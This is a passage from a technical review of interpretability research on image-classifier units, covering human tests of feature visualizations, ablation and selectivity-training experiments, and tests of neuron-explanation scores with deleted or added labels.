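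Participants saw nine images that activated a filter strongly and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. To make the task as easy as possible, one photograph came from the top of the filter's activation range and the other from the bottom.

The ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with real photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had intended only as a baseline. With the photographs, participants were also more confident and took about 3.7 seconds less per answer. Without any reference images, they were close to chance.

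A second experiment with 23 people found a wider gap, with 72% accuracy for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did only slightly better on filters that researchers had picked for their readable images than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference wasn't significant. Publications often print just one strongly activating image per unit, and in that format accuracy fell to about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

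The test images were also photographs, which might have given the photographs an unfair advantage over the synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues reply that these methods are meant to explain how units behave on natural inputs. They add that supporters of synthetic images present the images' independence from natural ones as a strength, because it supposedly lets them show more precisely what a unit responds to.

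This result answers the question of usefulness well, but even 92% is little evidence of selectivity for a class. The two test photographs come from opposite ends of the filter's activation range, so a participant can succeed by noticing, for example, that the filter responds more to fur than to sky, without knowing whether it responds most to one breed, all dogs or anything furry.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

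Supporters of synthetic images also claim that these images isolate the feature that causes a unit to respond. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in photographs with dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two causes the response. A synthetic image might show only the eye.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim on GoogLeNet. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. Fifty people took part in each of five conditions, which differed in the reference images.

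| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Real photographs, a mix of both, or photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66–67% |

The task was built around the synthetic images' supposed advantage, but they helped only a little, and no more than the alternatives did. Showing both kinds together, as supporters recommend, didn't help either. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible, without using any reference images, was right 63% of the time. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores.

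The test may have been too coarse to detect the precision that supporters claim. A large square that covers a dog's eye often also covers much of its face, and Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limit what the task can measure. Participants also tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation, so some trials may have been hard because the difference was small.

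*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a more recent version of the experiment, with 174 participants and several visualization methods and networks, and its results are somewhat more favorable to synthetic images. Both the method and the network significantly affected the odds of a correct choice, so a poor result for one method shouldn't count against all of them. However, the units came from the output layer, which training makes selective, so the results may not carry over to hidden units, where people need the images most.

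### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether better networks have units that are easier to understand. It repeated the two-photograph task on 767 units from nine networks, which ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

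People did no better with larger networks or with networks trained on more data. They were right about 80% of the time with real photographs for all the networks, and less often with synthetic images. They did slightly worse with the newest designs than with GoogLeNet. Synthetic images from a version of one network trained to resist adversarial examples were much more helpful than those from the ordinary version, but photographs still worked better.

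Zimmermann and colleagues also made the task harder for two of the networks by keeping the same reference images but taking the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. Units that people understood well in the easy version were not necessarily understandable in the harder one. This is the most direct evidence that images chosen or made to activate a unit very strongly reveal little about its more moderate responses.

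For a localist unit, though, the harder task would be unfair. One of ImageNet's 1,000 classes fills only the top 0.1% of such a unit's ranking, so a photograph at the 99th percentile belongs to some other class, and even nine perfect pictures of the right class would not help people with the task. Zimmermann and colleagues considered the related possibility that the strongest activations form a separate peak with its own meaning, but found that the activations tapered off smoothly. This suggests that the units they tested weren't localist.

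They also checked whether units that respond to few images are easier to understand and found no meaningful relation. A rectified unit's class selectivity index depends heavily on how rarely the unit is active, so this result gives some reason to doubt that a high index predicts an image people can understand.

The two-photograph task could overstate how well people understand a unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the least activating reference images show corn, and so does one of the two test photographs. A participant can choose the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to. The paper describes a control that replaces the strongly activating references with images that carry little or no information about the unit. If the task measured only understanding, people should score 50% in this control.

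Borowski's earlier results suggest this concern is justified. Accuracy tended to rise when participants saw the least activating images as well as the most activating ones, and three participants said the least activating images were important to their decisions. Some of the 80% to 90% accuracy with photographs may therefore come from knowing what doesn't activate a unit.

### When the picture and the unit come apart

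The picture for a unit can change completely while its response to photographs stays the same. *Don't trust your eyes* demonstrates this with deliberately altered networks. In one, the pictures for the whole output layer showed the wrong classes, but accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another, all 512 units in a hidden layer had nearly identical pictures, with no loss of accuracy. Such pictures would mislead an auditor who relied on them, but someone has to tamper with the network first, and the paper presents the demonstration mainly as a proof of concept.

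The paper's test of an unaltered GoogLeNet matters more for ordinary research. If a synthetic image for "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat does. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation between the activations in each layer, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

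The synthetic images had similarity scores close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, the image for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizza are. The similarity rose only in the last third. The images were made to activate output units, whose classes the researchers already knew, so an image can indicate the right class and still activate the earlier layers in an unusual way.

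The paper also proves a limit on what anyone can infer from a function's extremes. Someone who knows only the lowest and highest activations, and the images that produce them, can always guess the midpoint for a new image. The error is then at most

(highest activation − lowest activation) / 2.

No other way of using the same information guarantees a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any network unit, there is another possible unit with the same two extremes on which the prediction does no better than this. Without further assumptions, we can't be sure whether a new image's activation will be closer to the top or bottom of the range.

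This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be far from it. The participants who scored 82% with synthetic images clearly got some information from them. But the theorem means that we have to measure this success for each kind of network rather than assume it.

The critics would keep the technique. *Don't trust your eyes* calls the pictures useful for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it. It recommends combining them with photographs and other methods. Supporters largely agree. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualization on its own "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

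### Newer ways of making the pictures

Most of these experiments used the 2017 method, and clearer images might give better results. *VITAL* (2025) introduces a method designed to produce more understandable images and tests it with 58 participants. They rated how well an image fitted a given word and how well images for a hidden unit fitted the photographs that activate it most, and they described images in their own words. For the descriptions, the median similarity score was more than 0.2 higher with the new method than with the methods it was compared with. The new method also did best in a version of the two-photograph task.

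Synthetic images are therefore probably easier to read now than in Gale's experiment, and the same units might get more "yes" answers. When people grade a synthetic image by how well it fits a unit's top photographs, though, a perfect grade shows that the image summarizes those photographs but provides no information about the rest of the class.

Other recent methods search for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce a picture that strongly activates the unit, according to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. Some of them restrict the search to actual words. This makes the picture likely to show something that has a name, even if the unit responds to a pattern without one.

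## Whether networks depend on selective units

Selectivity scores and synthetic images show what makes a unit respond, but not whether the rest of the network uses the response. A hidden unit could separate buses from everything else perfectly and still have no effect on the output if the next layer gives it weights of zero. To find out whether a network depends on a unit, researchers have to intervene. They can silence the unit in a trained network (ablation) and measure how much worse the network performs, or train a new network in a way that changes how selective its units become.

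### Silencing one unit at a time

Morcos and colleagues silenced units in three image classifiers. The smallest was a fully connected network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 128 units in each of its two hidden layers. The second was an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the third was a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They silenced a unit by setting its activation to zero for every image (for a filter, the whole activation map), then recorded how much the loss on test images rose. The loss, which training minimizes, is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

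If a network relies mainly on its most selective units, silencing them should do the most damage. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity index and the damage from silencing it was 0.095, and silencing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. In the ImageNet network, silencing highly selective filters did no more damage than silencing unselective ones. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so silencing the more selective filters tended to do less damage.

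The negative correlation between selectivity and ablation damage is weaker evidence against the importance of selective units than it looks. Most of it came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Pooling the layers would also tend to produce a negative correlation by itself, because selectivity rises with depth in this network while ablation damage falls.

Morcos and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the index with mutual information, although there seemed to be some relationship in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network. They also compared the index with the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights, which engineers use to decide which filters to delete. The two were unrelated in the ImageNet network and negatively related in the CIFAR-10 network. So the index doesn't help to find the filters that matter more than others,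 although a simple measurement like the sum of the weights' absolute values can.

"On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization" suggested that highly selective units may harm a network. Part of the evidence came from batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread during training. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it had less selective filters than those trained without it, and kept their accuracy longer as the researchers silenced more and more filters in random order. Networks that had memorized randomly shuffled labels lost their accuracy sooner than networks that had learned real ones. Among 200 networks with the same design, the five that did best on new images withstood silencing better than the five that did worst.

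These results link good performance on new images to less dependence on individual units. They don't show that lower selectivity causes the improvement, because batch normalization changes many other aspects of training. Morcos and colleagues left open whether selectivity is harmful or helpful.

### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment with a different outcome. Bolei Zhou had also led the 2014 study that reported object detectors, so the group had a stake in the answer. They trained AlexNet and an 18-layer network, ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They silenced one unit at a time and measured the change in accuracy for every class separately. When all classes have the same number of test images, the change in overall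 accuracy is simply the average:

overall drop = sum of the class drops / number of classes.

One conv5 filter in an AlexNet trained on scenes responded most strongly to beds. Silencing it reduced overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Silencing a filter that responded to waterfalls reduced accuracy by 50 points for waterfalls and also lowered it for fountains and hot springs. Silencing more than half of the conv5 filters, one at a time, reduced accuracy by over 10 points for at least one class, while the overall drop was always below 1 point.

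Choosing the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, just as choosing the best of many classes exaggerates selectivity. Suppose silencing a unit turned, by chance, an average of 5% of each class's predictions from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. With 200 test photographs per class, as in Places, the change in a class's accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the worst-hit class would typically lose 6 or 7 points.

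Zhou and colleagues ran a control that largely answers this concern. They rotated a layer into random mixtures of its units, as in the Network Dissection experiment, and silenced one mixture at a time. Chance inflates the results for both mixtures and single units, because the worst-hit class is picked from all the classes each time. Silencing single units still damaged the worst-hit class more than silencing random mixtures did, in both AlexNet and ResNet18. The most damaged classes also matched the content of the units' top images, which wouldn't happen by chance.

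They then compared the damage with the class selectivity index. For overall accuracy, they confirmed the earlier finding that more selective units do less damage. For the worst-hit class the result was the opposite, with more selective units doing more damage. (The paper reports this as a negative correlation, apparently because it records a drop in accuracy as a negative number.)

Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class's accuracy would fall most when they silenced a unit. They trained a simple classifier on the conv5 filters of three copies of AlexNet and tested it on two other copies. Given a filter's selectivity index for every class, the classifier predicted the right class 38.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. Using the filter's overlap with visual concepts, as measured by Network Dissection, gave 38.7%. They describe this as outperforming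 the index, but the two test copies have only 512 conv5 filters in total, so the difference is three filters.

The classifier was wrong for more than 60% of the filters. It had only 768 filters to learn from, about two per class, so a larger training set might improve it. But a unit's index can also be highest for one class while the network depends on the unit most for another.

The damage doesn't show that these units are class detectors. Places has no class for beds, and the bed filter matters to several kinds of room because they all contain beds. This fits a code in which a unit responds to a feature that several classes share. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar mixture, with some units important for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

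### How both results can be true

Overall accuracy changes little when damage is limited to a few classes. Removing the bed filter lowered accuracy on youth hostels and bedrooms by a combined 38 points, but averaged over all 365 classes, that is a drop of only 0.1 points.

Overall accuracy is a poor test of whether selective units matter, because the most selective units can hardly affect it. If a unit is active for only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, setting it to zero changes nothing for photographs from the other 999, because the unit was already at zero for them. Even if the network then failed on every photograph in the unit's class, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. Silencing a unit that responds to 500 classes could in principle lower it by up to 50. The change in average loss isn't limited in this way, but it can still come only from the one photograph in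 a thousand that belongs to the selective unit's class.

This explains the ImageNet result fairly well, but MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes, so losing a whole class would lower average accuracy by 10 points. Many highly selective units in the MNIST network had little effect, so there must be another explanation for those units.

Redundancy may hide a network's dependence on selective units. Suppose a network's "bus" output for an image of a bus is 15, with three units contributing 5 each, and the strongest competing output is 8. Silencing one unit lowers the bus output to 10, so the network still classifies the image as a bus. Silencing two lowers it to 5, and the classification changes. A researcher who silenced the units one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

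Some training methods encourage redundancy. Dropout silences randomly chosen units at each step of training, and Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can become robust to this by copying information from one unit to several others. AlexNet's fc6 and fc7 layers are trained with dropout, so the network has learned to work without individual units in them, such as the supposed Monarch detector fc6.1199. If silencing that unit did no damage, we would therefore learn little about what it represents.

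Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of dropout by adding it to conv5. Silencing any one filter in the layer then did much less damage to the worst-hit class, and Network Dissection found far fewer filters that matched a concept. Batch normalization also reduced the damage. The damage from silencing a unit therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on the unit's selectivity.

Silencing several units together gets around redundancy. For each class in Places, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever conv5 filter reduced accuracy on that class the most. Removing five filters lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random filters made almost no difference. So accuracy on each class depends heavily on a small group of the 256 filters. If the researchers chose the filters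 and measured the drop in accuracy on the same photographs, the figures are somewhat too high, though probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

This experiment chose filters by the damage they did, so it doesn't show that the most selective filters are the important ones. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues that comes closer to testing this. According to their summary, the study confirmed that selectivity doesn't predict the damage from silencing single units, but the results of silencing many units cumulatively suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial. Leavitt and Morcos attribute the difference to redundancy.

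### Selective units that also respond strongly

The class selectivity index also ignores the size of a unit's activations, which weakens it as a predictor of damage. A unit with a mean activation of 0.19 for its preferred class and 0.01 for the rest has an index of 0.9, and so does a unit with means of 19 and 1. If their outgoing weights are similar, silencing the second unit removes 100 times as much input from the next layer.

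In *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022), Hayne, Suresh and colleagues measured the selectivity and magnitude of units separately in four networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. They defined a unit's selectivity for a class as its mean activation for that class minus its mean for other classes, without dividing by the sum of the two means, and its magnitude as its mean activation over all images. They sorted the units in each layer into four bands by selectivity, then divided each band into four by magnitude, which gave 16 groups of equal size.

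They then silenced one whole group at a time and recorded how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the 1,000 possible answers. In all four networks, silencing the group with the highest selectivity and the highest magnitude caused the largest drop. In AlexNet, this drop was usually far larger than those from silencing neighbouring groups. The effect varied a lot between classes. Silencing this group in AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, while silencing any group in any layer lowered "junco", a kind of bird, by no more than 60.

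Hayne and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each group's activations to see which groups carried the most information about a class. The classifier did well with groups that responded much more to the class than to other classes, but also with groups that responded much less to it. Silencing the groups that responded less had no effect on the network's ability to identify the class. A researcher can therefore read a class from units that the network doesn't use to recognize it.

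They think this explains the weak results of the earlier studies, because ranking units by selectivity alone mixes strongly and weakly active units and averages their effects. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment has limits. Their measure of selectivity already depends on magnitude, since units with larger activations can have larger differences between means. They tested AlexNet on 50 classes but the other networks on only eight. Silencing a group of strongly active units also gives the next layer inputs unlike any it received in training, which could do damage regardless of what the units represent. Silencing groups with high magnitude and low selectivity partly tests this. It did little damage in AlexNet and VGG16, but in MobileNetV2 high-magnitude groups were important more generally.

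### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos emphasize that no ablation study can show whether a network needed to learn selective units, because the network learned its task with those units present. Ablation shows only what happens when a unit is removed after training. To test whether networks need selectivity to learn, they changed how selective the units became during training.

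Image classifiers normally learn by minimizing a loss called cross-entropy. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term:

loss = cross-entropy − α × average class selectivity index.

They averaged the index over the units in each hidden layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many units would not dominate. They excluded the output layer because its units must be selective for the network to do its task. A positive α lets the network reduce its loss by making its units more selective, and a negative α by making them less selective. The magnitude of α sets the strength of this pressure.

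The experiments used two networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and two trained on CIFAR-10. Most settings had 20 copies, each trained from a different random starting point. The table shows the results of lowering the index in three of the networks. The lowered index values for the CIFAR-10 networks are rounded, and some are calculated from the reported reduction factors.

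| Network and dataset | Average index with ordinary training | Accuracy after lowering the index |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | Up from 51.6% to 53.6% at an index of 0.22; no different from the start at 0.12 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | Unchanged at 0.09; about 2 points lower at 0.01 |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.5 points lower at 0.07; about 1 point lower at 0.03 |

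In ResNet50, the fourth network, lowering the index improved accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by over 1 percentage point. In a follow-up study, summarized in the same researchers' position paper, less selective networks also coped better with naturally corrupted images.

Raising the index reduced accuracy in all four networks. In ResNet18 the drop was statistically significant even at α = 0.1, the smallest positive value tested. Accuracy was 6 points lower at α = 2 than at α = −2, and by α = 5 it had fallen to about 25%.

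The results for large positive values of α are not very surprising. A network that gives all 200 classes the same probability has a cross-entropy of about 5.3, so at α = 5 the selectivity term can matter almost as much as classifying the images. Equal positive and negative values of α may also disturb the network unequally, because an average index of 0.35 has more room to rise than to fall. The drop at α = 0.1 is more informative because the selectivity term is small there.

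Leavitt and Morcos checked several other explanations for the loss of accuracy. A unit can get a high index by responding to almost no images, but at α = 0.7, where accuracy had clearly fallen, most units still responded to at least 80% of images. In ResNet20, some units stopped responding altogether. Replacing the rectified units with leaky ones made all of these dead units respond again but did not restore the lost accuracy. The extra term might also have kept each unit on the class it happened to prefer early in training, but nearly all units changed their preferred class at least once, and introducing the term gradually gave similar results.

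The effect of lowering selectivity depended on the layer. Applying the pressure against selectivity only to the first three layers improved accuracy in ResNet18 and barely changed it in ResNet20. Applying it only to the last three lowered ResNet20's accuracy and raised ResNet18's by less than half a percentage point, and only when the pressure was weak. Claims about object detectors mostly concern late layers, where selectivity seems to be more useful or at least less harmful.

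These networks also had fairly unselective units to begin with. An index of 0.35 means a unit's mean activation for its preferred class is about twice its mean for the other classes, while the average index of 0.84 in AlexNet's fc6 layer corresponds to a ratio of nearly twelve. The experiments show that several networks can do without moderate class selectivity, but not what would happen if one trained AlexNet with the same pressure.

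### Whether the selectivity moved elsewhere

A network could satisfy the new loss without giving up selectivity. It could spread one unit's cat signal over fifty units, each of which also carries signals for other classes. No single unit would then have a high selectivity index, but the next layer could recover the cat signal with a weighted sum. Geometrically, the network would have rotated its selectivity away from the directions of single units.

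Leavitt and Morcos tested this in two ways. The first used canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of the units in one network that match weighted sums in another as closely as possible. Rotating a layer doesn't affect the result. If the pressure had only rotated the layers, networks trained with and without it should have been about as similar as two networks trained with the same pressure. They were less similar at every negative α in ResNet20, and at every negative α except −0.1 in ResNet18. The pressure therefore did more than rotate the layers, although this test can't show that the change was in selectivity.

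In the second test, the researchers looked directly for selectivity hidden in mixtures of units. For each layer, they searched for the rotation that gave the mixtures the highest average selectivity index, then measured that index on new images. The mixtures were always more selective than the units themselves, as expected after such a search. But their selectivity also fell as the pressure against selectivity increased, which is good evidence that it had not simply moved from the units into the mixtures.

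In the last two convolutional layers, however, the search found about the same amount of selectivity at every level of pressure. This makes sense because the output layer has to separate the classes using weighted sums of these layers' activations. The pressure seems to have moved class information from single units into combinations of units without removing much of it. The network still classified images well, so it could use a distributed code in these layers.

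The search can also miss the best rotation because it proceeds by small steps, so the true maximum could be higher than the result Leavitt and Morcos call an upper bound.

### What a lack of damage can show

Gale and colleagues object that this index is too ambiguous to show that selectivity is unimportant. A unit that responds equally to 53 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and to no others has an index of 0.9, so the "highly selective" filters whose removal did little damage in the ImageNet network may not have been selective for one class. The objection is weaker for datasets with ten classes, because averaging over fewer classes hides less and a unit must favour one class much more clearly to score 0.9. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results are therefore better evidence that class selectivity doesn't predict damage.

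At first sight, the replication with mutual information seems to answer the objection, but it mostly answers a different one. It deals with the worry that the index misses units with a little information about many classes. It says little about units that are devoted to one class, because mutual information ranks them low. If a unit is active for every member of one class and for nothing else, its activation provides

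0.47 bits with 10 equal classes

0.011 bits with 1,000 equal classes.

A unit active for half of the classes provides 1 bit in both cases. On ImageNet, a perfect class detector would therefore rank far below a unit that responds to 500 classes. The finding that neither score predicts damage doesn't settle whether a true detector would matter. Gale's group found no localist units in AlexNet's hidden layers with which to test this.

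The training experiments use the same index, but they are harder to dismiss. Training a network to lower its index could in theory produce many units like the constructed "raised" unit, which separated one class perfectly with an index of only 0.06. But Leavitt and Morcos found that top-k precision fell along with the index, which wouldn't have happened if the units still ranked one class above the rest. They got similar results when they trained networks to reduce d-prime, which doesn't depend on where zero lies. The ambiguity of the index is therefore unlikely to explain why networks can do without class-selective units.

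However, a network that can work without selective units may still use them when it has them. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that AlexNet does, since silencing its more selective units reduced accuracy on particular classes more. Leavitt and Morcos agree that ablation shows an effect of class selectivity in trained networks, and they ask why selectivity emerges if it isn't necessary.

Their position paper describes a stronger test. If a network relies on units selective for curves, silencing those units should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If it relies more on combinations of units, silencing a combination selective for curves should reduce accuracy more than silencing any single unit. Zhou and colleagues came close to this design by measuring the loss of accuracy on particular classes and comparing units with rotated directions. But the rotated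 directions were random, so the comparison favored the units. A stricter comparison would use directions chosen for their selectivity, as in the search for hidden selectivity.

Selectivity for simple features may matter to a network even if selectivity for whole classes doesn't. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which silencing units selective for edge orientation impaired classification more than silencing less selective units. In 2019, Bau and colleagues identified sets of units in image-generating networks that control whether features such as windows or people appear in the image. Leavitt and Morcos consider this a good example of a causal test because changing the units produced a specific, visible change in the output.

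## Tests of the measures with altered labels

Researchers can also test a score by changing the labels instead of the network. If "dog" describes a unit well, removing that label from half of the dog pictures should make it describe the unit less well, and a sound score should fall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, ICML 2025) applied this idea to 18 scores.

Their framework reduces every score to a comparison of two lists with one entry per input. One list, the activation vector, contains the unit's activations, and the other, the concept vector, contains a 1 for each input that shows the concept and a 0 for each input that doesn't, or a fraction if raters disagree. Evaluations from 19 earlier studies fit this form, including Zhou and colleagues' test with 60 images. The studies differ in the formula that compares the lists, the source of the labels, the choice of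 inputs, and whether an entry stands for a picture, a pixel or a piece of a word.

### The "pets" unit

Their example is a unit that is active only for pets. The dataset has six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active for the first three.

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
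| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision and recall are both perfect for "pet", but precision is also perfect for "animal", which is too general, and recall is also perfect for "dog" and "cat", which are too specific. Only intersection over union (IoU) identifies "pet" as the right label.

In the original paper, the names of the first two columns are reversed. Zhou's and Gale's groups treat the label as the truth and the unit as a detector of it, whereas Oikarinen, Yan and Weng treat the unit's activation as the truth and the label as a prediction of it. They acknowledge that the choice is arbitrary, but it reverses the names of several measures.

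| Quantity | Name if the label is the truth (Zhou, Gale) | Name if the unit is the truth (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the active inputs that have the label | Precision | Recall |
| Share of the labelled inputs that activate the unit | Recall | Precision |
| Average of Gale's recall and specificity | Balanced accuracy | Inverse balanced accuracy |
| Probability that a labelled input activates the unit more than an unlabelled one | Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | Inverse AUC |

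So when the 2025 paper criticizes human studies for measuring "only recall", it means the measure that Zhou's group called precision.

### Deleting and adding labels

The Missing Labels Test deletes each of a concept's labels with a probability of one half. This imitates a label that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. The Extra Labels Test keeps all the labels and adds the same label to randomly chosen other inputs, until about twice as many inputs have it. This imitates a label that is too general, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs.

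Suppose a unit outputs 1 for every member of a class and 0 for every other input, and the class makes up 0.1% of the inputs, as a typical ImageNet class does. The table shows what happens to each score, using Zhou's and Gale's names for the scores.

| Score | Correct labels | Half deleted | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
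| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Maximum informedness | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| Mean activation difference | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. It ranks labels in exactly the same order as IoU, because

F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

Maximum informedness changes little when half of a class's labels are removed, as when the Monarchs are split into males and females. If the class makes up a share p of the inputs, the false-alarm rate rises from zero to only p / (2 − p).

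The mean activation difference is the unit's mean activation for the class minus its mean for everything else. It is also the numerator of the class selectivity index. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested the difference but not the index, which does worse for this ideal unit. Doubling the labels halves the unit's mean for the class from 1 to 0.5 and leaves its mean for the rest at zero. The difference falls to 0.5, but the index stays at 1 because it divides the difference by the sum of the two means, which also falls to 0.5.

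Real units usually activate somewhat for other classes, which makes the index a little more sensitive. For the Monarch butterfly unit fc6.1199, doubling the labels at random would lower the index from 0.92 to about 0.85. Deleting half the labels would lower it by less than 0.002.

### Results for 18 scores

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng ran both tests on eight sets of units. Four sets were two output layers and two late hidden layers from image classifiers trained on ImageNet or Places scenes, with 365 to 2,048 units each. Two sets had 112 units trained to detect features of birds, such as wing colour. The last two were output units of the language models GPT-2-small and GPT-2-XL, for the 500 most common tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers also simulated ideal units that were active for as many as half of the inputs or as few as one in 10,000.

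They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in both tests, with both real and simulated units. The table shows averages for the real units and again uses Zhou's and Gale's names for precision, recall, balanced accuracy and AUC.

| Score | Fell when half the labels were missing | Fell when the labels doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
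| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Precision among the most activating inputs | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | Fail |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100% | Fail |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
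| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |

Precision never fell in the Extra Labels Test because adding labels cannot reduce the number of top inputs that have the label. This is a serious weakness of top-k precision, whether the labels come from raters or from output classes.

Maximum informedness is twice the balanced accuracy at the best threshold, minus 1, so it has the same weakness as balanced accuracy. Swapping the roles of unit and label doesn't help, because the versions of balanced accuracy and AUC that treat the unit as the truth pass the Missing Labels Test but fail the Extra Labels Test.

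The version of the area under the precision-recall curve that passed also treats the unit as the ground truth. The more familiar version, which uses the activation to predict the class, was borderline. It passed on the real units and failed in simulation only when the class made up about half the inputs. Doubling the labels then gives nearly every input the label, so precision is nearly perfect at any threshold.

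Most of the failures occur because the concepts are rare. Several of the failing scores did much better on the bird dataset, where every concept appears in at least 5% of the pictures. People who call a unit a Monarch detector usually want to know whether it responds to Monarchs rather than to a larger class. A high maximum informedness can't establish this, because a unit that responds to a class twice as large as the named one can also score high. Maximum informedness is still reasonable as a measure of discrimination, since it is meant to be independent of how rare a class is, and a unit active for all Monarchs does separate any random half of them from nearly everything else.

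Reporting precision next to informedness fixes this, and Gale and colleagues in effect do so. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng likewise found that the harmonic mean of two scores with opposite weaknesses usually passes both tests. The two versions of balanced accuracy pass when combined this way.

### How the choice of inputs can spoil a good score

A measure that passes these tests can fail them when it is computed on a skewed sample. In 2023, Bills and colleagues evaluated labels for units in language models using a correlation computed on a mix of the most activating inputs and random ones. In the 2025 tests, this "top-and-random" correlation fell for only 60% of units when the labels doubled.

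For a class that makes up 0.1% of the inputs, adding extra labels usually can't change the top-and-random correlation. The tests used 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, and only about one unlabelled input in 1,000 gets an extra label, so the chance that any of the 25 random inputs has one is about 2.5%. The simulation gave 2.7%. Huang and colleagues had already found in 2023 that labels with very high top-and-random correlations could have fairly low F1 scores.

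Tests that use generated images have missing labels from the start. For example, a method that compares generated pictures of dogs with ordinary photographs counts every photograph as a non-dog, although some show dogs. Researchers who use generated images tend to choose AUC or the mean activation difference, which missing labels hardly affect. For the same reason, these scores don't penalize a label that is too specific. *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, which reports the AUC and the average activation on generated images, has this limitation.

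The results also depend on the threshold. IoU and F1 passed on average, but in the output layer of the Places network they fell for only 56.8% of units when labels were missing. The Monarch unit may show why. At its top-60 threshold, deleting half the Monarch labels lowers the expected IoU only from 0.048 to 0.045, because most of the deleted labels belong to Monarch pictures that were already below the threshold. The score varies more than that depending on which labels are deleted, and it would fall by more than 0.001 in only about 58% of random deletions. If the threshold for the Places network also admitted far fewer pictures than a class contains, its units would behave in the same way.

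A threshold that is too low causes trouble in the other test. According to the paper's own derivation, doubling the labels raises IoU whenever

active unlabelled inputs / inactive unlabelled inputs > IoU.

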